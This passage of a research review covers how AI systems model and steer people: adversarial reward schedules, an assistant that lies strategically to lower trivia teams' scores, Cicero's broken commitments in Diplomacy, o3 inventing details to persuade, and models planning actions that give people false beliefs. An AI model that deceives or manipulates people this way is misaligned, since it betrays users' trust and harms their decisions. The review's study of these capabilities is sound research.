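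The state also passes three of the four tests proposed above for a player-state variable. It differs between people in the same situation, it responds to what each person had the chance to notice, and changing it would not change the adversary's count of the rewards. The fourth test is whether changing the state would alter predictions wherever a belief matters and nowhere else, which can hardly be checked in a task with two buttons. The state might represent a belief that the left square gives more reward, or just a habit of pressing left.

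Changing the instructions would distinguish a belief about the left square from a habit of pressing it. If participants had to find the square that pays less often, those who believed the left square paid more often would switch to the right, and those with only a habit would keep pressing left. The learner model has no input for instructions, so it would predict the same behaviour in both cases. Its state can fairly be called a player-state variable, but the data do not show that it represents a belief.

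In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues try to describe in more detail what the adversary changes. ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper under two different abstracts. The researchers replace the learner model with a network of four units, small enough for them to map its behaviour. They look for fixed points, the states in which the network settles if it receives the same input repeatedly, such as "pressed the first button, no reward".

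In the two-button task, the fixed point for that input moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under the adversary. If these figures are the log-odds of choosing a particular button, its probability rose from 44% to 75%. The fixed points for rewarded presses did not shift significantly. This suggests the adversary mainly alters how people respond to winning nothing, which fits the tactic of rewarding the target only occasionally. In the other listing of the paper, George and colleagues make the broader claim that adversaries reshape "the entire attractor landscape", which is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant shift for rewarded presses.

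George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed points before the manipulation predict how susceptible that person is (*r* = −0.60, with a slope of −0.86), and they propose using this to detect people at risk. But if susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, the slope would be −1 even if the starting point did not predict where the person ends up, because a higher start leaves a correspondingly smaller rise. It would be better to test whether the starting point predicts the share of target choices that the adversary later obtains.

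### A theory of trust against a fitted predictor

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared an adversary that used an explicit mental variable with one that did not. Teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing the answers, each student divided influence points among the three students and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. The assistant was right 75% of the time for ten rounds, and for the remaining 15 it chose when to lie to lower the team's score. When it lied, it sided with the student with the best record so far, provided that student was wrong.

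One version of the assistant planned its lies with a psychological model of trust. It treats a person's trust in a teammate as a random quantity with the distribution

Beta(1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ, 1 + *w*_f*n*_f),

where *n*ₛ and *n*_f are the teammate's past successes and failures, and the weights *w* set how much each counts. If both weights are 1, an assistant with six successes and two failures has an average trust of 7/10. One more failure lowers this to 7/11, or about 64%, so the assistant can calculate what a lie will cost it. The other version used a small neural network that predicted the influence points directly from who was right in the current round and over the last five.

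The attack by the neural network, which had no explicit variable for trust, lowered scores significantly (p < 0.01). The trust model's attack did not (p = 0.12), and the difference between the two was significant (p < 0.05).

This is weak evidence against mental variables in general. The trust model was a poor theory of trust, since its predictions of how students would divide their points were less accurate than assuming equal shares. The two attacks also had different objectives, planned over different numbers of rounds, and were tested on only 12 and 13 teams. One advantage of the explicit model was that Musaffar and colleagues could remove the assistant from its calculation to estimate what the team would have scored alone, which they could not do with the neural network.

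Both attacks were detectable to some extent. Students assigned fewer points to the assistant's answers as its mistakes accumulated, although by then it had already made the teams lose points.

### Influence learned from recorded play

A program can also learn to influence people without first building a simulated person. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs only on recordings of two people playing a version of the cooking game Overcooked. The programs then played new tasks in which their human partners' usual habits were inefficient. In one task, a soup earned double if the human delivered it.

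One program learned to put a plate on the counter beside its partner and leave to fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used a plate this way, but some players had left plates on counters, and others had picked up nearby plates.

Offline reinforcement learning joins such pieces by estimating the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. Suppose players with a plate beside them serve a soup half the time, and a soup served this way is worth 20 points. Ignoring anything else that might happen, the situation is then worth 10 points, and so is the act of putting a plate there. The program can estimate these values without modeling why a nearby plate attracts people.

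In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues gave the program an explicit representation of its partner. One network compresses the recent history of play into a short list of numbers, *z*, and another uses *z* to predict what happens next. The two networks train together, so *z* encodes whatever about the partner helps prediction. The program then chooses its actions using both the current situation and *z*. In this experiment, soups made only of tomatoes earned double, and the program learned to stand between its partner and the onions, then move away once the partner headed for the tomatoes.

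This version earned clearly more with human partners than one that received the same history but had no separate training for *z*. To check that people had changed their behavior, Hong and colleagues also paired every program with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the programs did about equally well with that partner, so the advantage came from influencing people rather than from cooking better.

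The result is the best evidence in these studies that a variable for a person's current state helps a system steer that person. Unlike in the trust model, nobody specified what the variable, *z*, should mean. It could encode a plan to use onions, or merely that the partner has been walking towards them, and the program could use either to decide when to block the way. The experiment is also small, with ten participants playing all the programs and 20 recorded games for each kitchen.

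### Outside the recorded data

An adversary is trained to find situations in which people behave in a particular way. These situations may be rare in the data used to build its model of people, and the model's predictions are least reliable for rare situations. Worse, if the model wrongly predicts that an unusual sequence of rewards will work very well, training will push the adversary towards that sequence.

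In the two-button task, the adversary obtained 76.4% target choices from the learner model but 70% from people, so it achieved about three quarters of the expected shift from 50%. With simulated Q-learners, where the learner model was fitted to plenty of data from the same kind of learner, the expected and actual figures were almost equal. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those in the fitting data, which could account for some of the gap.

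They kept their networks small to limit such errors. They also propose collecting new data from people who face the adversary, refitting the learner model, and repeating the process. Hong and colleagues use a training method that lowers the estimated value of actions absent from the recordings. This makes a program more cautious, but also less likely to discover kinds of influence that nobody has come close to trying.

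The tasks are narrow. Participants in the two-button task made 100 choices for a cent each, and could not ask questions, talk to each other or switch to a better game. People outside the laboratory can do all of these things, but a real system might have more data on each person and might not have to give both options equal rewards.

The task is also too narrow to show what the learner models lack. If participants were told halfway through that each square had 25 rewards, many would presumably start trying the other square. A learner model that receives only presses and outcomes could not predict this change.

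## Go, chess and Diplomacy programs that use human-move predictions against people

A game program can turn a human-move predictor against its opponent by choosing moves that do well against the replies people usually make, even if a perfect player would refute them. Go back to the queen position just before Black moves the knight to d7, and suppose that a quiet move would leave Black with a 50% chance of winning. The knight move is slightly worse if White saves the queen, leaving Black with 45%, but far better if White doesn't, at 96.5%. An engine that expects the best reply values the knight move at 45% and rejects it. A program that expects 30% of players to leave the queen attacked values it at

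0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.965 ≈ 60%

and plays it. The gamble is worthwhile if more than about 10% of players err. It requires only the probability of each reply, which is the first grade of player model. Whether White overlooked the bishop or decided that the attack was worth a queen makes no difference to the sum.

### KataGo's predictions by rank and year

KataGo is an open-source Go program that became superhuman through self-play. In July 2024 its developers released a second network that learned to predict moves from a large number of human games. Users can have it imitate players of any rank from 20 kyu, which is near-beginner level, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 9 dan. For each rank, they can choose modern openings or those of 2016, before AlphaZero changed how people play. The network can also imitate professionals of any year from 1800 to 2023.

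KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* compares predictions for the same position at three ranks. The network predicts that a 20-kyu player will simply follow White's last move, that a 1-dan player will choose among several moves with good local shape, and that a 9-dan player will attack one specific weak point, one of the best moves on the board. Its predictions also reflect changes in fashion. According to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, those for one early corner invasion by professionals change sharply between 2017 and 2018.

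Rank and era are trait variables, so this network's design requires the second grade of player model. The user supplies these traits, but the network could also help estimate them. A reply in the same discussion proposes adding up, for each rank, the logarithms of the probabilities the network gives at that rank to the moves a player made. If all ranks start out equally likely, this is Bayes' rule. For example, if the 5-kyu setting gives each of 20 moves a probability 1.1 times as high as the 1-dan setting does, the odds favour 5 kyu by 1.1²⁰, or 6.7 to 1. Nobody had tested the idea at the time. KataGo's *Extra Networks* also suggests using the network in teaching, since a mistake that somewhat stronger players also make may be less worth reviewing than one they avoid.

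As with Maia, search makes the predictions less human-like, except at high dan levels. At those levels, the network without search gives only a strong player's "first instinct with no reading" (Go players call calculation "reading").

### Two networks in one search

KataGo, Leela and AlphaZero all search by following one line of play at a time to a new position, which the network then evaluates. Each such trip adds a visit to every move along the line. In the standard version, which Joshi (2025) sets out in *Search-contempt*, the search picks at each step the move *a* with the highest value of

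Q(*a*) + *c* · P(*a*) · √N / (1 + N(*a*)).

Q(*a*) is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through move *a*, P(*a*) is the probability the network gave the move in advance, N(*a*) is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits for all moves in the position, and *c* is a constant. At first P largely determines which moves the search visits, but later Q does. This applies to the opponent's turns as well as the program's own, so the search ends up assuming that both sides play well.

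KataGo's documentation describes several ways to bring the human network into this process.

| Purpose | What the human network does |
|---|---|
| Reviewing a game | Directs about half the visits at the current position towards likely human moves, without affecting KataGo's evaluations |
| Playing strongly in a human style | Supplies move probabilities, which KataGo lowers for moves that its own search rates badly |
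| Estimating how a game between people would go | Directs about 90% of visits on both sides' turns |
| Playing against a particular rank | Directs about 80% of visits on the opponent's turns only |

In the last case, KataGo evaluates a move mostly by averaging over the replies that players of the chosen rank would make, as with the 60% for the knight move. It can therefore, in principle, aim for positions that these players misplay. KataGo's documentation recommends the setting for handicap games and for "trying to elicit trick plays", but warns that it may not work well, or may work so well that it backfires. The documentation presents the setting as something to experiment with and gives no win rates.

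KataGo's recommended settings reduce the search's visits to human moves that lower the opponent's winning chances by about 25 percentage points or more. In the queen position, leaving the queen attacked lowers White's chances by 51.5 points, from 55% to 3.5%, so the settings work against the trap. KataGo would therefore give more weight to small and medium-sized mistakes than to the disastrous ones a weak player is also likely to make. This is prudent if the human network overestimates how likely disastrous mistakes are, but it discards some of the information in the network's predictions.

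### Mistakes that self-play cannot find

KataGo learned some strategy against weaker opponents without any human games. In some of its self-play games, one side could search up to eight times as much as the other, and the network received this difference as an input for both sides. The stronger side learned to prefer positions where a shallow search goes wrong, while the weaker side learned to prefer simple ones. Because the same network played both sides, any trick that worked too well soon stopped working, which left general strategy for exploiting a deeper search.

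This helps against people, who also calculate less than KataGo, but it covers only the mistakes that KataGo would make with less time to search. In the queen position, the threat is a single capture, which an engine would find even with almost no time. A human-move predictor can learn from game records that people often miss it, which no amount of self-play between engines would reveal.

### How Leela learned to play without a queen

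In odds chess, the stronger side starts without a piece. Ordinary engines miss chances in these games because their evaluations assume perfect replies. Every continuation is scored as lost, which leaves little basis for choosing a complicated position over a simple one.

Leela's developers first handled piece-odds games with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine estimate its winning chances as though the opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* lists a contempt of 450 rating points for an early bot. The setting is a single assumption about the opponent's strength and contains no information about which mistakes people make.

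The developers drew on human data when they retrained Leela's networks for particular handicaps. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training on games at knight odds against an engine that emulated strong human play. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on home computers and tunes their settings, identifies the imitators first used in the project as Maia 1900, Maia 2200 and two networks called Elite (*One million games by LeelaOddsBots*). *LeelaQueenOdds*, by notune, says that Maia 1900 helped create the training data for the queen-odds network and that the network was trained "specifically to win against humans".

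Leela used human games indirectly. The imitators learned from people's games, and each odds network learned from 100,000 to 500,000 games against such imitators. The process as described does not use the more than one million games that the bots have played on Lichess.

Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the training games, explains in the same thread why the two networks never swap colours. The odds network learns to play well for the side without the piece and to expect human-like moves from the other side, so its search can look for moves that people are likely to miss. As a side effect, the queen-odds network rates its starting position, a queen down, as completely equal.

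A long search, however, overrides a good prediction of the opponent's errors. As visits accumulate on White's turns in the queen position, saving the queen scores better and receives nearly all later visits. The value of the knight move falls from 60% towards 45%, and the engine abandons the trap. Joshi measured the effect at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With ordinary search, Leela won 23% of games with 100 visits per move and 35% with 800, but only 25% with 20,000.

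Joshi's remedy, search-contempt, is to stop the simulated opponent from learning. On the opponent's turns, the search works normally for a small number of visits and then freezes their distribution. If N₀ is that limit and N₀(*a*) is the number of those visits that went to move *a*, the search afterwards picks *a* with probability

N₀(*a*) / N₀,

no matter how badly the move turns out. The queen-odds bot's recommended limit is 40 visits when it plays White. If 12 of the first 40 go to moves that leave the queen attacked, 30% of all later visits will too, and the knight move keeps its value of 60% however long the search continues. With this change, Leela's win rate rose from 37% with 100 visits to 58% with 800 and 82% with 20,000. Against people online, the bots gained about 150 rating points, which is enough to turn an even match into an expected score of 70%.

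Freezing also prevents the simulated opponent from finding good defences that need more than a few visits. Mcgowan says that newer versions divide the visits between ordinary search and the frozen distribution to prevent the resulting blunders. The developers are also considering giving the human-like network a separate search at each of its turns, so that it would not benefit from what the rest of the search had discovered. This would keep the opponent's information separate from Leela's own, which is necessary for attributing a blind spot to the opponent. However, it would still simulate what a typical player would find rather than what the current opponent has found.

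### Results against masters

| Opponents | Handicap | Time per player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| GM Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | Behind 3–4 with one game left |
| GM Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| GM Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Won 9.5–4.5 |
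| Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports the results against Nakamura, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports those against the top 50 and the players in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the match conditions, and Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) quotes the score before the last game.

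In March 2026, masters played more than 400 blitz games against a bot that gives up its queen in return for one knight, using the slower of the time limits on offer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Xiong credited his many earlier fast games against the queen-odds bot. The bot did not adapt to Xiong.

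The masters had much more trouble in fast games. In the slower games in Jerusalem, where the players' average rating was 2166, Leela performed at about 2321 without a rook, compared with 2909 in blitz. That difference of nearly 600 points is somewhat larger than the usual human gap of about 500 between the two speeds. Leela's wins in Jerusalem mostly came from deep complications that masters can usually work out given enough time, and everyone who beat it at rook odds had an accuracy score of at least 97%. Much of Leela's success may come from superhuman calculation in messy positions. The gain from search-contempt is better evidence that expecting human errors helps, because it was measured between versions of the same bot.

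The Jerusalem games also showed a limit of preparing for one kind of opponent. When the opening goes badly, Leela often allows a draw by repetition, as if any opponent could hold their own against it in an even game. Weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on and often lost. As a result, Leela performed better against titled players, at 2417, than against the field as a whole. A setting for the opponent's rank, like KataGo's, might stop it from allowing draws against people it would probably beat. As built, the odds bots need only the first grade of player model and a fixed assumption about strength.

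### Traps on the board and promises in words

A chess program can exploit a false belief without having caused the opponent to hold it. Suppose White believes the queen is safe, which is true until the program, playing Black, moves its knight. White may not notice the change, despite seeing every piece and knowing that Black is trying to win. Chess players sometimes choose a move because it looks harmless, in order to influence what the opponent believes. A program that picks the same move from a table of likely replies need not represent how the move looks.

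Diplomacy lets players influence each other's beliefs much more directly, through negotiation. Seven players compete for territories called supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate in private, then reveal their orders simultaneously. Units can support one another, even across countries, so players need allies, but no promise is binding. For example, Germany can promise England that it will go elsewhere, then attack Norway when England believes the promise and leaves it undefended.

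### Cicero

Meta's Cicero was the first program to play Diplomacy at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained it on records of 125,261 online games, about a third of which included messages. They needed human data because self-play alone had produced poor allies, since a program that learns only from copies of itself can settle on conventions that people don't share or expect.

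In Cicero, one model predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far. A planning algorithm adjusts these predictions according to how much each action would benefit the player taking it, and chooses Cicero's own orders. The result is an intent, a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is talking to. A language model turns the intent into a message, and filters reject messages that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the intent or strategically poor. Cicero recomputes its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest one at the end of the turn.

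Cicero fills its own half of the intent with the orders it really plans to give this turn. It fills the other player's half with the action that is best for Cicero among those the player is reasonably likely to take. A message can therefore be honest about Cicero's plans and still push the other player towards an action that benefits Cicero.

Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

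Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero infers players' "beliefs and intentions", which sounds like the third grade of player model. The description is fair for intentions, because two players with identical positions can get different predicted plans depending on what they have said, and a new message can change either plan. But an intent is defined by behaviour, as the set of actions that the two players in a conversation would most likely take if it stopped there. Nothing in the design requires a variable for what England thinks Germany will do. The prediction model could learn from the records that players who receive a promise often leave a border open, and Cicero could use this without representing the trust that explains it.

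### Whether Cicero deceives

Press reports praised Cicero's trickery, while its designers had tried to make it honest. Both descriptions have some basis. Suppose Cicero, playing Germany, tells England that it will move to Sweden, and that is the move it plans to make. A message from France then changes the best plan, and Cicero attacks Norway instead. The message to England matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it, but England is now acting on a false belief that the message created. Telling England about the attack would be strategically poor, so a filter might well block that message.

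If deception requires a statement that is false when made, Cicero did not deceive England. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition. It counts an uncommunicated change of plan as deception even without deceptive intent, because the change alters the listener's beliefs and affects what the listener does. This definition is more useful for preventing harm, since England loses Norway whether Cicero lied or changed its plan later. Deception in this broader sense reveals little about what Cicero represents, because a program can break a promise simply by replanning.

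To measure broken commitments and persuasion in Diplomacy, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a parser to extract proposed moves from messages, then compared those moves with players' plans before negotiation and their final orders. A commitment was broken if a player promised a move and did not make it. A player was persuaded if they dropped an earlier plan for a move someone suggested, for example if Germany planned to enter the North Sea but went to Sweden at England's request. Human players also marked the messages they considered lies, including their own.

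Cicero played two dozen games with people, totalling more than 200 hours of human play, and won nearly every time, even against top players. But it was less deceptive and persuasive than the humans, who could reliably tell it was a machine.

Cicero's design partly explains this result. Cicero asks for actions that the other player was already fairly likely to take, and the measure doesn't count a request as persuasion if it matches the player's existing plan. The measure also misses messages that stop an ally from changing sides, and it may count changes of plan that players made for their own reasons. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute Cicero's wins to skill at changing players' minds.

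In another experiment, copies of Cicero played each other in 180 games. In each game, three of the seven players could send messages, which were either full English, only the parts about game actions, or random messages from old games. Players with the best kind of message gained about 0.2 more supply centres than those with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Those playing France gained 2.8 more centres than those playing Russia. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins mainly through tactics. But these games cannot show how much its messages affect people, because copies of Cicero may already predict one another well enough to cooperate without talking.

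### Diplomacy with general-purpose language models

Later Diplomacy agents often have no specially trained predictor of human moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiations. In a case study of persuasion, a model plays France, which has only four supply centres left and faces an alliance of all the other powers. The model is told to improve the others' attitude to France during one round of negotiation, using a given method such as reasoning, and is warned that they will expect manipulation.

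*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics that language models and people use in their messages, on the grounds that earlier work focused on who wins.

Neither the instructions nor the software requires a language model to represent what the other players believe, so the agents' design alone does not establish that they belong in any of the four grades. The case study has a more suitable target than Cicero's league games, because success depends on the other powers' recorded attitudes to France as well as on supply centres. An attitude is closer to a mental state than a move is, but Diplomacy players may have good reason to fake their attitudes.

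## Persuasion games in which the target's knowledge and values are hidden

A program can win at Diplomacy through tactics alone, so its victories are weak evidence that it models what other players believe. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a game in which one player tries to persuade another, the target, and can win reliably only by considering what the target knows and wants. The paper compared people with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. In 2026, Moore and colleagues repeated the test with o3, a model from April 2025, and then replaced the programmed target with people. When o3 had to find out what the target knew and wanted, it failed against the program but often persuaded people.

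### Three proposals and nine facts

The persuader and the target exchange messages about three policy proposals, for example on regulating language models or taking meat off a school menu. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose a particular proposal, called A. The target knows five of the facts and has its own likes and dislikes.

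The game below adapts an example by Moore and colleagues, with invented details where they give none. The target likes all three things, so an increase in any of them counts as +1 and a decrease as −1.

| Proposal | Safety of language models | Speed of development | Public trust | Target's total at the start | Total with all nine facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | Increases (target unaware) | No effect | 0 | 1 |
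| B | No effect | Increases (target unaware) | Increases (target unaware) | 0 | 2 |
| C | Decreases (target unaware) | Increases | No effect | 1 | 0 |

The target starts by preferring C. To win, the persuader should disclose that A speeds up development, which raises A to 1, and that C reduces safety, which lowers C to 0. Either fact alone would only produce a tie, which the programmed target settles by keeping its earlier choice. The persuader also has to withhold the two facts about B that the target doesn't know, since they would raise B to 2. Every game has two facts that help the persuader, two that hurt, and five that the target already knows.

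Which facts the persuader should disclose depends on what the target knows and likes. If this target disliked fast development, the first disclosure would make A less attractive. The persuader's screen shows the target's knowledge and preferences in the revealed condition, but in the hidden condition the persuader has to ask about them.

A persuader who states *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

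(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of never stating either harmful fact, and the second is the chance that both helpful facts come up among the other seven. The product peaks at 7.5%, at six facts.

### Playing against a program

In the first experiment, the target was a program that Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. It always chooses the proposal with the highest total value given the facts it has. It treats every disclosure as true and answers questions truthfully, but it gives no information unless asked, and rhetoric has no effect on it. GPT-4o classifies each message as a disclosure, a question about the bot's information or preferences, or neither, and the bot sends a scripted reply.

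o3 played about 200 games in each condition. The human results came from the 2025 study, in which 124 people played 202 hidden and 199 revealed games. In the hidden condition, o3 won 6% of games and people won 29%. In the revealed condition, o3 won 65% and people won 22%. Both differences between o3 and people were highly significant (p < 0.001), but the difference between people's two scores was not significant.

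In hidden games, o3 disclosed 5.3 facts on average. A persuader who stated five facts at random would win 7.4% of the time, so o3 did no better than guessing. People disclosed only 2.5 facts on average. Stating that many at random would win between 2% and 5% of games, so many people must have chosen their facts deliberately. People also asked 6.1 questions per game, compared with 4.7 for o3. Their individual results ranged from losing every game to winning every one.

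The rise from 6% to 65% shows how useful information about the target's mind is to a persuader that can act on it. People gained nothing from the same information, perhaps because they struggled to work out the consequences of up to 17 pieces of information.

Moore and colleagues interpret o3's results as associative theory of mind, which maps cues to behaviour, and people's results as evidence of causal theory of mind. They argue that a persuader in the revealed condition can simply match the available facts to the target's likes. This seems to understate o3's performance. To choose the right two facts, a persuader must predict what the target would prefer after learning them, given what it wants. That means predicting how a change in belief will affect a choice, which is the main use of a causal model. The revealed condition supplied the information about the target that o3 otherwise lacked.

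### Playing against people

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as targets. The researchers told each target what to like and dislike, and paid a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those standards. In the third experiment, targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey, so a persuader could also win by changing what the target cared about.

| Target | Condition | o3 | People | Games kept (o3, people) | Significant difference? |
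|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | About 200, 202 | Yes |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% | About 200, 199 | Yes |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 43, 44 | No (p = 0.10) |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 35, 62 | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 23, 57 | No (p = 0.58) |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 18, 48 | Yes (p = 0.013) |

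The results with human targets come from few games. The second experiment had 152 participants and 413 games. Moore and colleagues dropped 47 games because the players did not finish them and another 182 because the target's first choice did not fit the assigned values, which left 184. The third experiment had 79 participants, and the same rules left 146 of 422 games. The 94% comes from 17 wins in 18 games, after the researchers excluded 65 others in that condition.

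Correcting for multiple hypotheses raises the last p-value in the table from 0.013 to 0.051. However, restoring the games with unexpected first choices makes o3's lead in the revealed condition of the third experiment clearer, and makes its lead in the hidden condition also significant (p = 0.028 after correction). It also removes the significant difference between o3's hidden and revealed scores. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that o3 persuaded people at least as well as other people did, but much less certain that information about a human target's mind helped it.

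### Whether persuasion and theory of mind come apart

Moore and colleagues conclude that a system can persuade people effectively without using planning theory of mind, the use of a causal model to change someone's mind. Their best evidence comes from checking whether the facts disclosed in the human games would have persuaded the rational bot. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of its human targets, but its disclosures would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. Nearly all the successful persuasion, by o3 and by people, worked in some way other than supplying the right two facts.

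In the second experiment, every target chose at least as well as the bot would have on the same facts. Of the targets, 61% made the same choice as the bot, 20% made an equally good one, and 19% made a better one. Some probably accepted the persuader's proposal when it was no worse for them, whereas the bot kept its first choice.

o3 also used arguments that the game did not contain. In one published transcript from the third experiment, it promoted an ocean-energy proposal by describing turbines that turned at under five revolutions per minute and a 2% royalty for local towns. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise or lower energy production, the health of marine life and local income. Invented details like these could persuade a person but not the bot.

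Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have won by overwhelming targets with information, since it disclosed more facts than people did in every experiment. Their statistical controls give this explanation little support. The number of distinct facts disclosed did not predict success in either of the two experiments with human targets, and in the second of these, longer messages were associated with less success. But the count covers only the nine facts in each game, so it excludes everything o3 made up.

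The conclusion that persuasion does not require planning theory of mind is well supported. The claim that o3 lacked this ability is less secure, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge several other explanations for its failure against the bot:

- o3 may be bad at planning over several messages or at keeping track of who knows what, even if it understands how beliefs and desires produce choices.
- The bot is an unusually uncooperative partner. Language models learn mostly from conversations in which people volunteer relevant information.
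- The classifier sometimes misread messages. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater counted as disclosures.

The classifier cannot explain much, because o3 won 65% of revealed games with the same classifier in place. Planning is a more plausible alternative explanation, and the 2025 study contains some evidence for it. Moore and colleagues gave o1-preview several versions of the hidden game, with 20 games in each. It normally won about 20% of these games. When they included an example of a successful game in the prompt, it won 60%. When they required each move to be either a question or a disclosure, it won 80%, about as many as when it could see the target's mental states. A hint suggesting that it ask questions did not help.

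o1-preview could collect information about a target's mind and use it, but it seldom did so unprompted. Moore and colleagues count knowing what to ask as part of theory of mind because it requires a model of the other player. That is reasonable, but failing to ask is easier to fix than lacking a concept of belief would be. The researchers do not report the same tests for o3.

Persuaders also have less need to question human targets. In the second experiment, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game and still persuaded half its targets, some of whom presumably revealed their preferences without being asked. But these revealed preferences cannot fully explain the result, because if o3 had used them to select the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot too.

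### Newer models

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can give people particular beliefs without talking to them. The model moves characters and objects around a simulated building until a list of statements is true. One goal might be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model should take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception. Harder goals involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

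Six models each attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people split the same tasks among themselves, using a click-and-drag display. On the 440 tasks that required at least one false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time. People succeeded on 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 34%. Two older Claude models almost never succeeded. People and models did better when every belief they had to produce was true.

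GPT-5 can evidently plan a series of actions that leaves someone with a false belief. This is stronger evidence than passing an ordinary false-belief test, in which the model only predicts where someone will look. But the characters always go where the model sends them and form beliefs only from what they see, so a model can do most of the task by assuming that people believe what they last saw. GPT-5's success rate also varied more than people's when Slater and colleagues moved the same problems from, say, a hotel to a military base. They suggest that models may rely more on linguistic associations than people do.

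In this task, the model never has to find out what anyone believes, because everyone starts in the same room and the model controls what each character sees afterwards. The task therefore does not test what was hardest for o3, and in this respect it resembles MindGames with the target's mental states revealed.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) examines how models handle another player's ignorance. Two players, each with a profession, must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Both always know whether each player knows the other's profession. For example, a baker and a gardener might be given the words "oven", "spade", "herb" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "herb" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the baker knows both professions, the baker should choose "spade", since the gardener has no reason to think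 of baking. If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "time", the common word unrelated to either profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices nearly every time in the first two cases. Most of the other 13 models did so only 20–30% of the time in the second case, usually because the better-informed player did not allow for the other's ignorance. In the third case, players tended to choose the word that suited their own profession, and even Gemini had trouble unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew.

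These mistakes resemble that of an observer who sees the bishop in the queen position and assumes that White has seen it too. Gemini largely avoided them when one player knew more than the other, which suggests that this weakness is not built into language models. But the test has only ten sets of words, which Rocca and colleagues generated with Gemini itself. The test also states what each player knows, so it does not show whether newer models would ask the questions that o3 did not ask.

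### What personal information adds to persuasion

Outside laboratory games, most research on tailored persuasion gives the persuader facts about a person's background rather than a full list of what that person knows and wants. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) arranged 600 ten-minute debates in which 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

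GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who had none. GPT-4 without the information raised them by 22%, which was not significant. The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it (p = 0.04). In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues replaced this with a non-significant result, an estimated 49% increase in the odds with a 95% interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The trial therefore doesn't establish that personal information helped GPT-4, though a large benefit remains possible.

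*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that personalisation had a reliable but very small benefit. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Personalisation moved their opinions an extra 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. By comparison, a model simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points.

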